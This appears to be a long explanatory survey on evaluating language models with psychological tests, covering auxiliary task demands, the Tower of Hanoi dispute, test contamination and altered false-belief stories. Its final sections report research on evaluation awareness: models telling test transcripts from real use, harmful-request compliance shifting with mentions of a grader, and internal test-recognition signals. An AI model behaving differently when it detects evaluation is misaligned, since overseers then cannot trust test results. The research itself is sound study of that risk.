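The difference between the answer a model writes and the probabilities it assigns to possible answers matters especially for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a participant can work out what someone with outdated information will think. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign the right completion a higher probability than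 a wrong one.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two further causes of misleading failure. The first is that a model may not get enough computation. One experimental model can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. It was given a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, shortened here to "I had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The second cause is interference from memorised answers, which can still disrupt the replies of small transformers trained on a kind of addition when they have developed a general method.

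### Which excuses count

A claim that an auxiliary demand caused a model's failure needs its own evidence. Otherwise, someone could explain away any failure, and no test could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Several kinds of test can support or refute such a claim.

Hu and Lewis predicted that if Qwen 1.5 14B was doing 1-back, its wrong answers would be the previous letter, and they almost always were. An overloaded memory would more plausibly have produced a mixture of letters. Because the 1-back explanation predicted a specific error, it has much more support than an explanation that fits any pattern of errors equally well.

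Researchers can also remove the demand and see whether the failure disappears. Firestone describes a project that did this with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

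The change to the test must not supply the ability that the test was meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary demand to be conceptually independent of the ability under study. Judging grammar explicitly, for instance, is a separate skill from tracking it. Independence is harder to establish for letter puzzles that ask a model to apply a change like ABC to ABE to a new string. Language models can solve these, but Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do poorly. If so, a model that can count by running code should solve the puzzles. Critics could still argue that keeping track of positions is part of finding the analogy, and no experiment can settle that until the two sides agree on what the ability includes.

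A fair comparison also requires people and models to face comparable demands. In a 2022 study, people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt in 2023, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to check whether an auxiliary factor, rather than a lack of ability, caused a failure is to look inside the model, but many such explanations can be tested from behaviour alone.

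### Long answers in the Tower of Hanoi

A 2025 dispute shows why explanations that excuse a model's failure need to be checked against the data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on several puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, each model had to write out every move. A program checked that the moves were legal and reached the goal, but didn't require the shortest solution. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight, and the models wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of failure. The paper concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

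Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had largely measured the models' ability to produce long lists. At about 10 tokens per move, the shortest solution for N disks needs roughly this many tokens:

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ᴺ − 1)

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning. The table compares this limit with the length of the answer. Its last column shows the chance of a flawless list if, for illustration, a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

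| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

The output limit makes it impossible to give a full list of moves for 13 or more disks, so failures at those sizes are not evidence about planning. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes up about 4 per cent of it. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

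Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could produce a general method, but not that they could work it out themselves, because programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and probably in training data.

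In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and defended the rest of their conclusion. The first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, so the models were not just running out of space near the end. Random sampling of tokens didn't explain the failures. At a temperature of 0, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it solved 18 per cent of those puzzles. The models also did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

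That last result is evidence against the output-limit explanation, but it also weakens the claim about planning. If a model fails at the same point even when it doesn't have to find a plan, the difficulty is probably in carrying out a long procedure. As the table shows, a small, constant error rate would be enough to make accuracy fall steeply between five and eight disks. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though, since Claude sometimes made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

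*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether output limits explained the failure by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. This rules out answer length as the main cause for that model, but success still required every move to be legal, so small errors could still accumulate. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which looks more like a failure to follow a plan than a copying error.

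Another puzzle in the Apple study had a simpler flaw. Pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that held three, under rules about who could be left together. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but the study still counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that their models already failed with three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only solvable versions, handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a puzzle's solution was evidently a poor guide to its difficulty.

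The two sides also disagree about what should count as success. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses software to a student who wants a computer to do the integrals in a maths exam. This objection is fair if the claim is about step-by-step execution, but a working program does refute the claim that a model can't solve the Tower of Hanoi. All of these results come from models of early to mid-2025 and don't establish a limit on later ones.

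### Agents whose tools stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the idea of card sorting to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agents had to schedule meetings and could look for a free slot with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time. Over 90 turns, the working group could change at three points, and the agent's only clue was that some calls began to fail. Ye's main score multiplies the results after each change:

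Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Here, s is the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group after a given change, and K is the number of points in the run where a change could occur. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn.

| Model | Φ, standard prompt | Φ, with added instruction |
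|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5 had almost the same score under the standard prompt, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with one or both of the others. An agent that sent half its calls to the working group throughout would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13, over three stages, even if it found every slot. When the working group changed to one that had not worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87 per cent of its turns. Its low score came mostly from redundant calls, which the added instruction told it to stop making. The rise to 0.86 is therefore weak evidence that the instruction revealed an ability to switch, because GPT-5.5 was already finding the right tools most of the time.

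MiMo more often missed the working group altogether. After a change to a new group, it did so on 34 per cent of turns with the standard prompt and 44 per cent with the added instruction. It had clearly settled on the previous group in only 2 of 16 runs, so Ye attributes its failures to not forming a rule. But the study tried only one added instruction, and a different wording might have worked better.

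DeepSeek came closest to perseveration in the clinical sense. In 12 of 16 runs it had settled on one group before the change, and when it missed the new group, it always went back to the old one. The added one-paragraph instruction nevertheless raised its overall score from 0.38 to 0.74, so at least in this model, a pattern that a clinician might read as inflexibility was partly a default that the instruction could change.

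The instruction also changes what the test measures. In card sorting, the examiner doesn't tell people to switch after an error, because working that out is part of the task. A high score with the instruction shows that an agent can follow a switching policy. Finding out whether it adopts one unprompted requires a test without the instruction. Making the failures clearer had little effect alone. When Ye made failed tools return a message that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's score on one sequence of changes went from 0.06 to 0.05, although only five runs used the clearer message. A company deciding whether to rely on such an agent would need results under the prompt it plans to use, and the share of tasks completed would be more useful to it than Φ.

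## When the model has already read about the test

Ye added an instruction telling the agents in advance to switch as soon as a tool failed. A model can pick up similar advice from its training text, because psychologists have described card sorting, n-back and the Iowa Gambling Task in many papers, textbooks and web pages. Contamination is a model's exposure, in training, to a test's items, procedure, scoring or expected results. Machine-learning researchers worry mostly about the items, since a model that has memorised an exam will pass it whatever its ability. With psychological tests, the other kinds of exposure can matter just as much, and some raise the score while others lower it.

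### Four things a model may know

Knowing the items matters most when they are the same every time, as in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short list of problems with tempting wrong answers. Its most famous problem, about the prices of a bat and a ball, has the same form as Hu and Frank's chair-and-coat problem. A model that saw the solution in training can repeat it without having to override the tempting answer, so its score comes out too high. N-back and digit span are safer in this respect because researchers can generate a new sequence for every run.

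Knowing the procedure is a bigger problem for card sorting. Even a newcomer who reasons perfectly makes errors when the rule changes, but someone who knows that it changes after ten correct answers, and which rule comes next, can avoid them all. A score better than perfect reasoning alone allows is therefore a sign of prior knowledge. That knowledge can also mislead a model, since NeuroCognition, the 2026 set of three tests, changes the rule after five correct answers. A model that answered as if the rule changed after ten would gain nothing from what it had read.

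The Iowa Gambling Task is even easier to beat this way. Published descriptions usually label the losing decks A and B and the winning ones C and D. A model trained on these descriptions can draw only from C and D and reach the maximum score of 100 without learning from wins and losses. People start without this information, so a near-perfect first block of 20 cards suggests prior exposure to the task more than fast learning.

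Knowledge of the scoring matters most for questionnaires, which have no correct answers. A model that knows which answers count towards depression or agreeableness can raise or lower its score, depending on what its training favours. This knowledge adds little on most performance tests, because the instructions already make clear what a good answer is.

Published human results can pull a model's score towards the human average, lowering it if the model could do better than that. This could undermine any claim that a model resembles people. For example, papers report that people do worse on the n-back task as n rises, so a model could show the same decline by imitation. Hu and Lewis's results make imitation less likely for the weakest models they tested, whose wrong answers fitted the 1-back task.

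Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a model on human results. They built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including n-back, digit span and the Iowa Gambling Task. They then tested it on data from people they had left out of the training. We calculate from their figures that the model gave these people's actual n-back answers a typical probability (geometric mean) of 67 per cent, up from 59 per cent before the extra training. Centaur is useful for predicting what people do, but human-like errors from a model trained on human results are no evidence that it has a human-like memory limit.

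### Practice and secrecy in human testing

People tend to do better on a test the second time, which psychologists call a practice effect. They may remember some items or know what to expect. To reduce or correct for this, psychologists use parallel versions with different items, leave long gaps between sessions, or compare a patient's improvement with that of healthy people who also took the test twice. Publishers restrict the sale of many clinical tests to qualified professionals, and professional codes require psychologists to keep the materials secure.

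Parallel versions don't help much with card sorting, because part of the difficulty is discovering that the rule can change, and a person can only discover this once. The second time, even with new cards, the person is looking out for a change, so the score depends less on making sense of an unfamiliar situation. A patient whose score improves may have recovered some flexibility or may just remember how the test works.

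This problem is harder with language models. A returning patient has usually seen the test only as a participant, whereas a model's training text may include the examiner's instructions, the scoring rules and decades of commentary. Publishers can restrict access to the test cards but not to the journal articles that explain them. A psychologist can ask patients whether they have taken the test before, but most developers don't publish their training data. But reading about a test is different from practising it, and a model may recognise the Stroop task and still fail it.

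### Asking the model what it knows

The simplest check is to ask the model to reproduce the test. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, did this with 21 models and four questionnaires covering personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked for the item's wording, and measured how close the response was in meaning to the real item. They also blanked out the key word in each item and asked the model to supply it. In three more tasks, the models had to say which trait an item measures, say how many points each answer earns, and pick the answer that would produce a requested score.

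| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an item (similarity, 1 is best) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.32, from a short definition of the trait |
| Filling in the key word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.64 | None established |
| Matching items to traits (F1, 1 is best) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.20, from guessing among five traits |
| Scoring the answers (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.60, from guessing on a five-point scale |
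| Producing a requested score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.73, from guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires show strong contamination, but the evidence is uneven. On average, the models recalled items no better than someone who wrote down a general definition of the trait being measured. GPT-5 did clearly better. It also filled in 79 per cent of the missing words, although the rest of the sentence often makes the missing word easy to guess.

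The near-perfect matching of items to traits is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems. One item from a short version of the personality questionnaire reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved". Anyone who knows what extraversion means could match this item to the trait without having seen the questionnaire, and could probably also work out that agreeing should lower the score. The baselines assume blind guessing, so beating them doesn't show whether a model remembered the items or understood them. A better comparison would use newly written items about the same traits. If the models did equally well on those, their success would not depend on having seen the originals.

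The last task shows that some models can steer their scores when researchers ask them to. They may not do this when they answer a questionnaire normally, but a researcher who reports that a model is agreeable has to consider that possibility, because the model has evidently learned enough to do it.

A poor result on these checks doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either. Llama 3.1 405B was off by 2.29 points on average when it scored the answers, which is worse than guessing, probably because it misunderstood the task or the format. A model may also refuse to recite a copyrighted test, or be influenced by a test it can't recite.

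A test's pictures, like its wording, can end up in a model's training data. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at projective tests, in which people describe ambiguous pictures and a psychologist interprets their descriptions. They showed Google's Gemini a picture from the Thematic Apperception Test and asked whether it knew the picture, what story the picture told, and what the test was for. Gemini named the test, identified the picture as Card 12F, and gave common interpretations, such as fear of ageing. This evidence is thin because the paper shows only one picture, and Gemini's reply mentions GenPT, the paper's own unpublished method, so some information about the work had apparently reached the model before it answered.

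Different checks for contamination can give very different estimates. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. A web search found close matches, with the answer, for 13.8 per cent of them. When they hid a word or a wrong option and asked six models to restore it, they counted 72.5 per cent as contaminated. The first method misses paraphrases and pages that the search engine doesn't return, while the second counts words that a good reader could guess from the context. Some of the data also look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answered only 29 per cent of the original questions correctly in a related experiment and never restored a hidden word, which suggests that the scoring program failed to parse its replies.

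### Looking for memorised wording

Researchers who have access to token probabilities can look for memorised text without asking the model to recite it. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) relies on the fact that a model predicts a familiar passage almost perfectly after the first few words. The method adds up the log probabilities of the tokens from the start of a question. The total falls at first and then levels off for the first line of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, but it keeps falling for a paraphrase of the same line.

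Binz and colleagues applied this method to Psych-101, using an exponential curve to describe the running total:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the text, A is the size of the total fall, and B is how quickly the curve levels off. At x = 1/B, the curve has fallen 63 per cent of the way, so a large B means that the model could predict the rest after only a short stretch of text. Binz and colleagues treated a prompt as possibly contaminated if log B was 1 or more, which is a B of at least 2.7 if they used natural logarithms. They found no evidence of contamination in any of the experiments.

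The current version of LogProber replaces this curve with a score based on the area under the sorted values, and a score below 1 suggests contamination. Yax and colleagues tested it on Llama 1 7B, a model from early 2023. The original Cognitive Reflection Test problems scored −0.40 on average, while newly written equivalents, such as one about a scarf and a hat instead of a bat and a ball, scored 2.64.

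Yax and colleagues then deliberately contaminated copies of the model. When they trained a copy on the new problems together with the solutions, its accuracy rose and LogProber detected the contamination. When they trained a copy to produce only the solutions, its accuracy also rose, but LogProber missed the contamination because the copy had never learned to predict the words of the questions. When they trained a copy on the questions alone, LogProber detected contamination even though accuracy had not improved. LogProber can therefore show that a model is familiar with the questions, but not whether its scores are inflated. Yax and colleagues had also not tested whether it detects training on questions that are very similar but not identical.

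This limits what the clean result for Psych-101 can show. Binz and colleagues wrote the text versions of the experiments, so much of the wording was new. A model trained on hundreds of papers about the Iowa Gambling Task could identify the losing decks and still be poor at predicting the exact wording of these instructions. The check also covered each transcript only up to the first human choice, so it didn't test the choices, which came from public data. The result is reasonable evidence that Llama had not memorised the prompts, but not that the experiments were missing from its training data.

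Another method samples many answers to the same question and treats near-identical answers as a sign of memorisation. But a model can also be consistent because it is good at the task. Asked for the next character in 178178178…, most models will give the same answer even if they have never seen the question. When Yax and colleagues tested the method, it flagged MMLU questions as contaminated even for a control model that they had not trained on those questions. The method would be of little use for n-back or card sorting, where a capable model should give the same correct answer every time.

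### Why new items solve only part of the problem

Since detection is unreliable, many researchers write new items. Wang and colleagues generated 28 ambiguous scenes and 13 inkblots with image software, wrote 97 sentence openings, and had experts review the material. A model can't have memorised interpretations of pictures that didn't exist when it was trained. But the new inkblots follow the design of the old ones, so a model may still identify the type of test and give answers that psychologists consider healthy.

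New pictures also don't make a test valid. Wang and colleagues gave language models the profiles of 15 people with known levels of depression and tried to identify each person's level from the models' answers. Their method identified 3 or 6 of the 15 correctly, depending on which model interpreted the answers, while a standard questionnaire identified 2. Guessing among the four levels would get about 4 right.

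New items have the same limitation on performance tests. A model can still recognize the n-back procedure when the sequence of letters is new. The textbook solution to the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of disks, whatever their colours. On a card-sorting test with invented symbols, a model still has an advantage if it knows that the rule will change.

*Centaur* contains some evidence that what a model learns from one test carries over when the story is changed. Psych-101 includes an experiment in which people make two choices in a row to find treasure, presented as a story about spaceships. Binz and colleagues tested the model on a version about magic carpets that it had not been trained on. It typically gave people's choices a probability of 60 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the original Llama. Training on the spaceship story had apparently improved its predictions for the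 carpet one. Changing the story to avoid contamination would have removed the familiar words but kept the structure that the model had learned.

If a model already knows the usual strategy for a test, researchers have to change the test's structure so that the strategy fails. In the Iowa Gambling Task, they could make the high-paying decks the profitable ones overall. A model would then lose money by following the textbook strategy and do well by learning from the results. Published human scores would no longer apply, so the researchers would also have to test people on the new version.

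### Altered false-belief stories

The best-known test of this kind involves theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, know and want. In one standard story, a container holds ice cream but its label says "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label. Children pass such tests when they understand that Anna believes something false. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, report that GPT-4 solved 90 per cent of these problems in a study by Michal Kosinski. Tomer Ullman then changed one detail by making the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, but GPT-3.5 still gave "jam" a probability of 95 per cent.

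In a later and larger test of the transparent version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8 per cent of the time, whereas guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent. The models tended to give the answer that is correct in the standard story rather than answer at random, as they would if they were relying on memorised material.

Pi and colleagues proposed another explanation. A reader has to infer that Anna looks at the container, sees what is in it and recognises it, and the models may have missed one of these steps. The researchers tested this by spelling out the steps one at a time.

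| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

GPT-4's jump to 90 per cent shows that it was not repeating the standard answer regardless of the text. The smaller gains in the control versions suggest that the extra length and the mention of a mental state explain only part of the improvement. However, the test is meant to measure whether the model can work out what Anna knows, and the successful version nearly provides the answer by stating that she recognises the contents. The experiment locates the failure quite precisely, but it doesn't show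 that the failure lies outside theory of mind.

An easier version of a story is a useful check, because extra difficulty can't explain a failure on it. In an example from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie puts a ring in one box and Michal moves it to another. Natalie has a false belief about where the ring is if she is out of the room during the move, but not if she stays and watches. ChatGPT got the story right when she was out of the room but wrong when she watched. The paper attributes this to exposure to the Sally-Anne test, the classic version in which a character leaves.

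Some reasoning models show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces benchmark results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. At its lowest reasoning setting, o3-mini got 62.5 per cent of false-belief questions and 65.5 per cent of true-belief questions right. At the highest setting, the figures were 99.5 and 28.5 per cent. The average stayed at 64 per cent, so a study that reported only the average would have missed the change. A study that used only false-belief stories would have reported near-perfect theory of mind. More reasoning doesn't always lower true-belief accuracy. With o1, another OpenAI model, it rose from 37 to 49 per cent.

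de Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, since models may by now have trained on his. They gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four passed the simplest standard stories. On ten of the fourteen altered ones, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70 per cent of the marks without it, so current models are much less fragile than GPT-3.5 was.

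Almost every model failed the other four stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. No model got any marks on the two stories of this type. On the two with transparent containers, GPT-5 got half the marks and the other models got none.

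Claude's remark looks like direct evidence that it matched the story to a familiar test, but de Haan and colleagues disagree. They argue that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room, and that working it out from words alone takes many steps. The question is also a little ambiguous, since Adu might glance at the chest first out of habit. Testing people on the same stories would help to settle how hard and how ambiguous the stories are. An experimenter could also independently vary whether the prompt names the test and whether the story is altered.

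*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a 2026 study of 41 open models, notes that researchers still disagree about whether the false-belief task is a valid measure for language models. If a model passes the original story but fails an altered one, its success on the original was not enough to establish a general ability. The model may have relied on memorised stories, missed an inference about the scene, or been given an unclear question.

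### Altered analogies

Letter-string analogies, the puzzles in the dispute about counting, raise the same question but allow better controls. In a 2023 study by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, GPT-3 matched or beat students on many of these problems. *Response* (2023), an early challenge to that result, used an invented alphabet and also made the solver move two letters along (ABC to ABE) instead of one (ABC to ABD). Changing both at once makes it hard to tell whether a model fails because the alphabet is unfamiliar or because the problem is harder.

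Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two better. They kept the same types of problem but reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, and showed the new alphabet with each problem. They also tested 263 people. On the simplest problems, changing the alphabet hardly affected people's accuracy, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right and GPT-4 got 45 per cent. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly and the alphabet made little difference, so we can't tell from those problems whether familiarity helped.

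The new alphabets could still be harder for a language model because of the counting that Webb and colleagues blamed. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), GPT-4 reached roughly human performance once it could run code. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet. That rules out a complete misunderstanding of the alphabet, but a model could still miscount during a longer problem.

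Lewis and Mitchell's second experiment used grids of digits with one empty cell to fill in. They changed the grids in two ways.

| Share correct | Original grid | Empty cell moved | Digits replaced with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Memorised grids are unlikely to explain this pattern. A program had generated the problems, and replacing every digit with a symbol had almost no effect on performance, though it should have made stored answers useless. Moving the empty cell lowered performance sharply. In the original format, the empty cell is always last, so the model can solve the problem by continuing the text. When the empty cell comes earlier, the model has to use the cells after it and then go back. GPT-4 could always point to the empty cell in a simple grid, so it understood where the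 answer belonged. The drop shows that its skill depended on a particular layout. This is a real limitation, but the model could have it without having seen the test before.

Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, suggests that models may be sensitive to small changes because they have memorised the task. Lewis and Mitchell's third set of problems shows that this sensitivity may have another cause. GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was a better analogy to a third. In Webb's data, it chose correctly for 16 of 18 problems when the right answer came first and for 11 when it came second. Swapping the answers doesn't make a problem harder, so difficulty can't explain the gap, but a preference for the first option would produce the same gap even in a model that had never seen the stories.

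## When the model responds to being tested

What a model has read about a test may affect its answers, and therefore its score. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with human participants, who may change their behavior if they guess what a study is about.

### Participants who try to help

The psychiatrist Martin Orne wanted to know whether hypnosis gives one person unusual control over another. For comparison, he needed a task that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse to do. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how hard it was to find one. His team gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Another group had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the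 next, and they also continued for several hours. Participants later said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they suggest that people will do a great deal because it is part of an experiment.

Orne argued that participants also want the experiment to succeed. They try to work out the hypothesis and behave in a way that supports it, often without being fully aware of it. He used the term demand characteristics for the cues from which participants infer what a study is about. These include the laboratory, the experimenter's remarks, the procedure itself and rumours about the study. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment can easily guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne suspected that subtle cues have the most influence, because participants who see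 clearly what the researcher hopes for may tend towards the opposite behaviour in an effort to be honest.

Orne tested the idea on sensory deprivation, which researchers had reported to disturb thinking and perception. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich, so they were not deprived of anything. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. The other group had no button and believed they were the controls. Thirteen of the 14 measures differed between the groups in the direction Orne's team had predicted, six of them significantly at a lenient 10 per cent level. Expectation alone could therefore produce some of the effects that researchers had blamed on sensory deprivation.

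Orne proposed several remedies. The simplest is to question participants afterwards, starting with a broad question about what they think the study was for and not accepting "I don't know". He warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which both sides have a reason to avoid the truth because the researcher may have to discard the data of anyone who guessed the hypothesis. Participants may also work out the hypothesis afterwards from their own behaviour, so Orne showed the procedure to uninvolved people from the same population and asked them what the researcher was trying to prove and how they would have behaved. If their predictions match the real results, demand characteristics are a plausible explanation, though not a proven one. In his hypnosis research, he also asked people who couldn't be hypnotised to pretend that they were, and they deceived even experienced hypnotists.

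### Small effects in most online studies

Later experiments suggest that people seldom change their behaviour just because they know the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 online participants. Giving randomly chosen participants information about the study's purpose, in some cases the exact hypothesis, did not change the results on average. Paying some participants to answer as the hypothesis predicted had detectable effects in some experiments, but none on average across all of them.

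Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. Their 2,254 participants played a game about sharing money, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was testing, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed participants' behaviour.

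Economists have tried to measure the largest effect that experimenter demand could have. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately put pressure on participants and used their responses to estimate the range in which uninfluenced behaviour would fall. Mummolo and Peterson describe the effects in that study as modest. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) applied strong pressure in opposite directions to the two conditions of four classic experiments. The pressure never removed or reversed a real effect, but in the larger online samples it sometimes produced a significant difference where there should have been none. A large sample makes even a slight response to pressure detectable, which matters when a study collects thousands of replies from one model.

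These studies used surveys and economic games, mostly online, so their findings apply less to face-to-face laboratory work like Orne's. They also apply poorly to language models, because developers train chat models to act on what the prompt contains, while a person can read a hypothesis and ignore it.

### Recognising a test is only the first step

Demand characteristics can change a model's score only if the model recognises the test, infers the expected result and changes its answer to match it. Each step needs separate evidence, because Woodley and colleagues' participants knew the expected result and still didn't change their behaviour.

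Most recent research on models concerns the first step, recognizing that the current input is a test, which AI researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family did best, so models released since then may do better still.

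Some of this apparent recognition comes from superficial features. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models, the best of which reached 0.714. When they used prompts that separated the format of a test from its purpose, Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing, because it called almost anything in a benchmark format a test. This shortcut would usually give the right answer for neuropsychological tasks, because few users send a chatbot single letters and allow it to reply only "m" or "–".

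Nayan and colleagues also examined whether statements about testing change models' behaviour. They gave 35 models a set of harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests and 13.2 per cent of those introduced with a warning that a grader would assess the response. But compliance also fell, to 12.2 per cent, when the introduction said the situation was real. If models simply behaved better when they thought they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any remark about consequences makes these models more cautious.

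Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies gave no sign that the model recognised it was being tested, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which replies did, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. Artificially strengthening the signal did make several models mention testing more often, so it can influence what a model writes.

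Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report that the internal signal grows steadily with size across 15 models. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly, a tenfold increase in size raised the AUROC by only about 0.07. Training models to follow instructions made a bigger difference, raising it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Both results could be correct, since one study measured internal activity and the other measured answers.

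### The limits of asking a model what it thought

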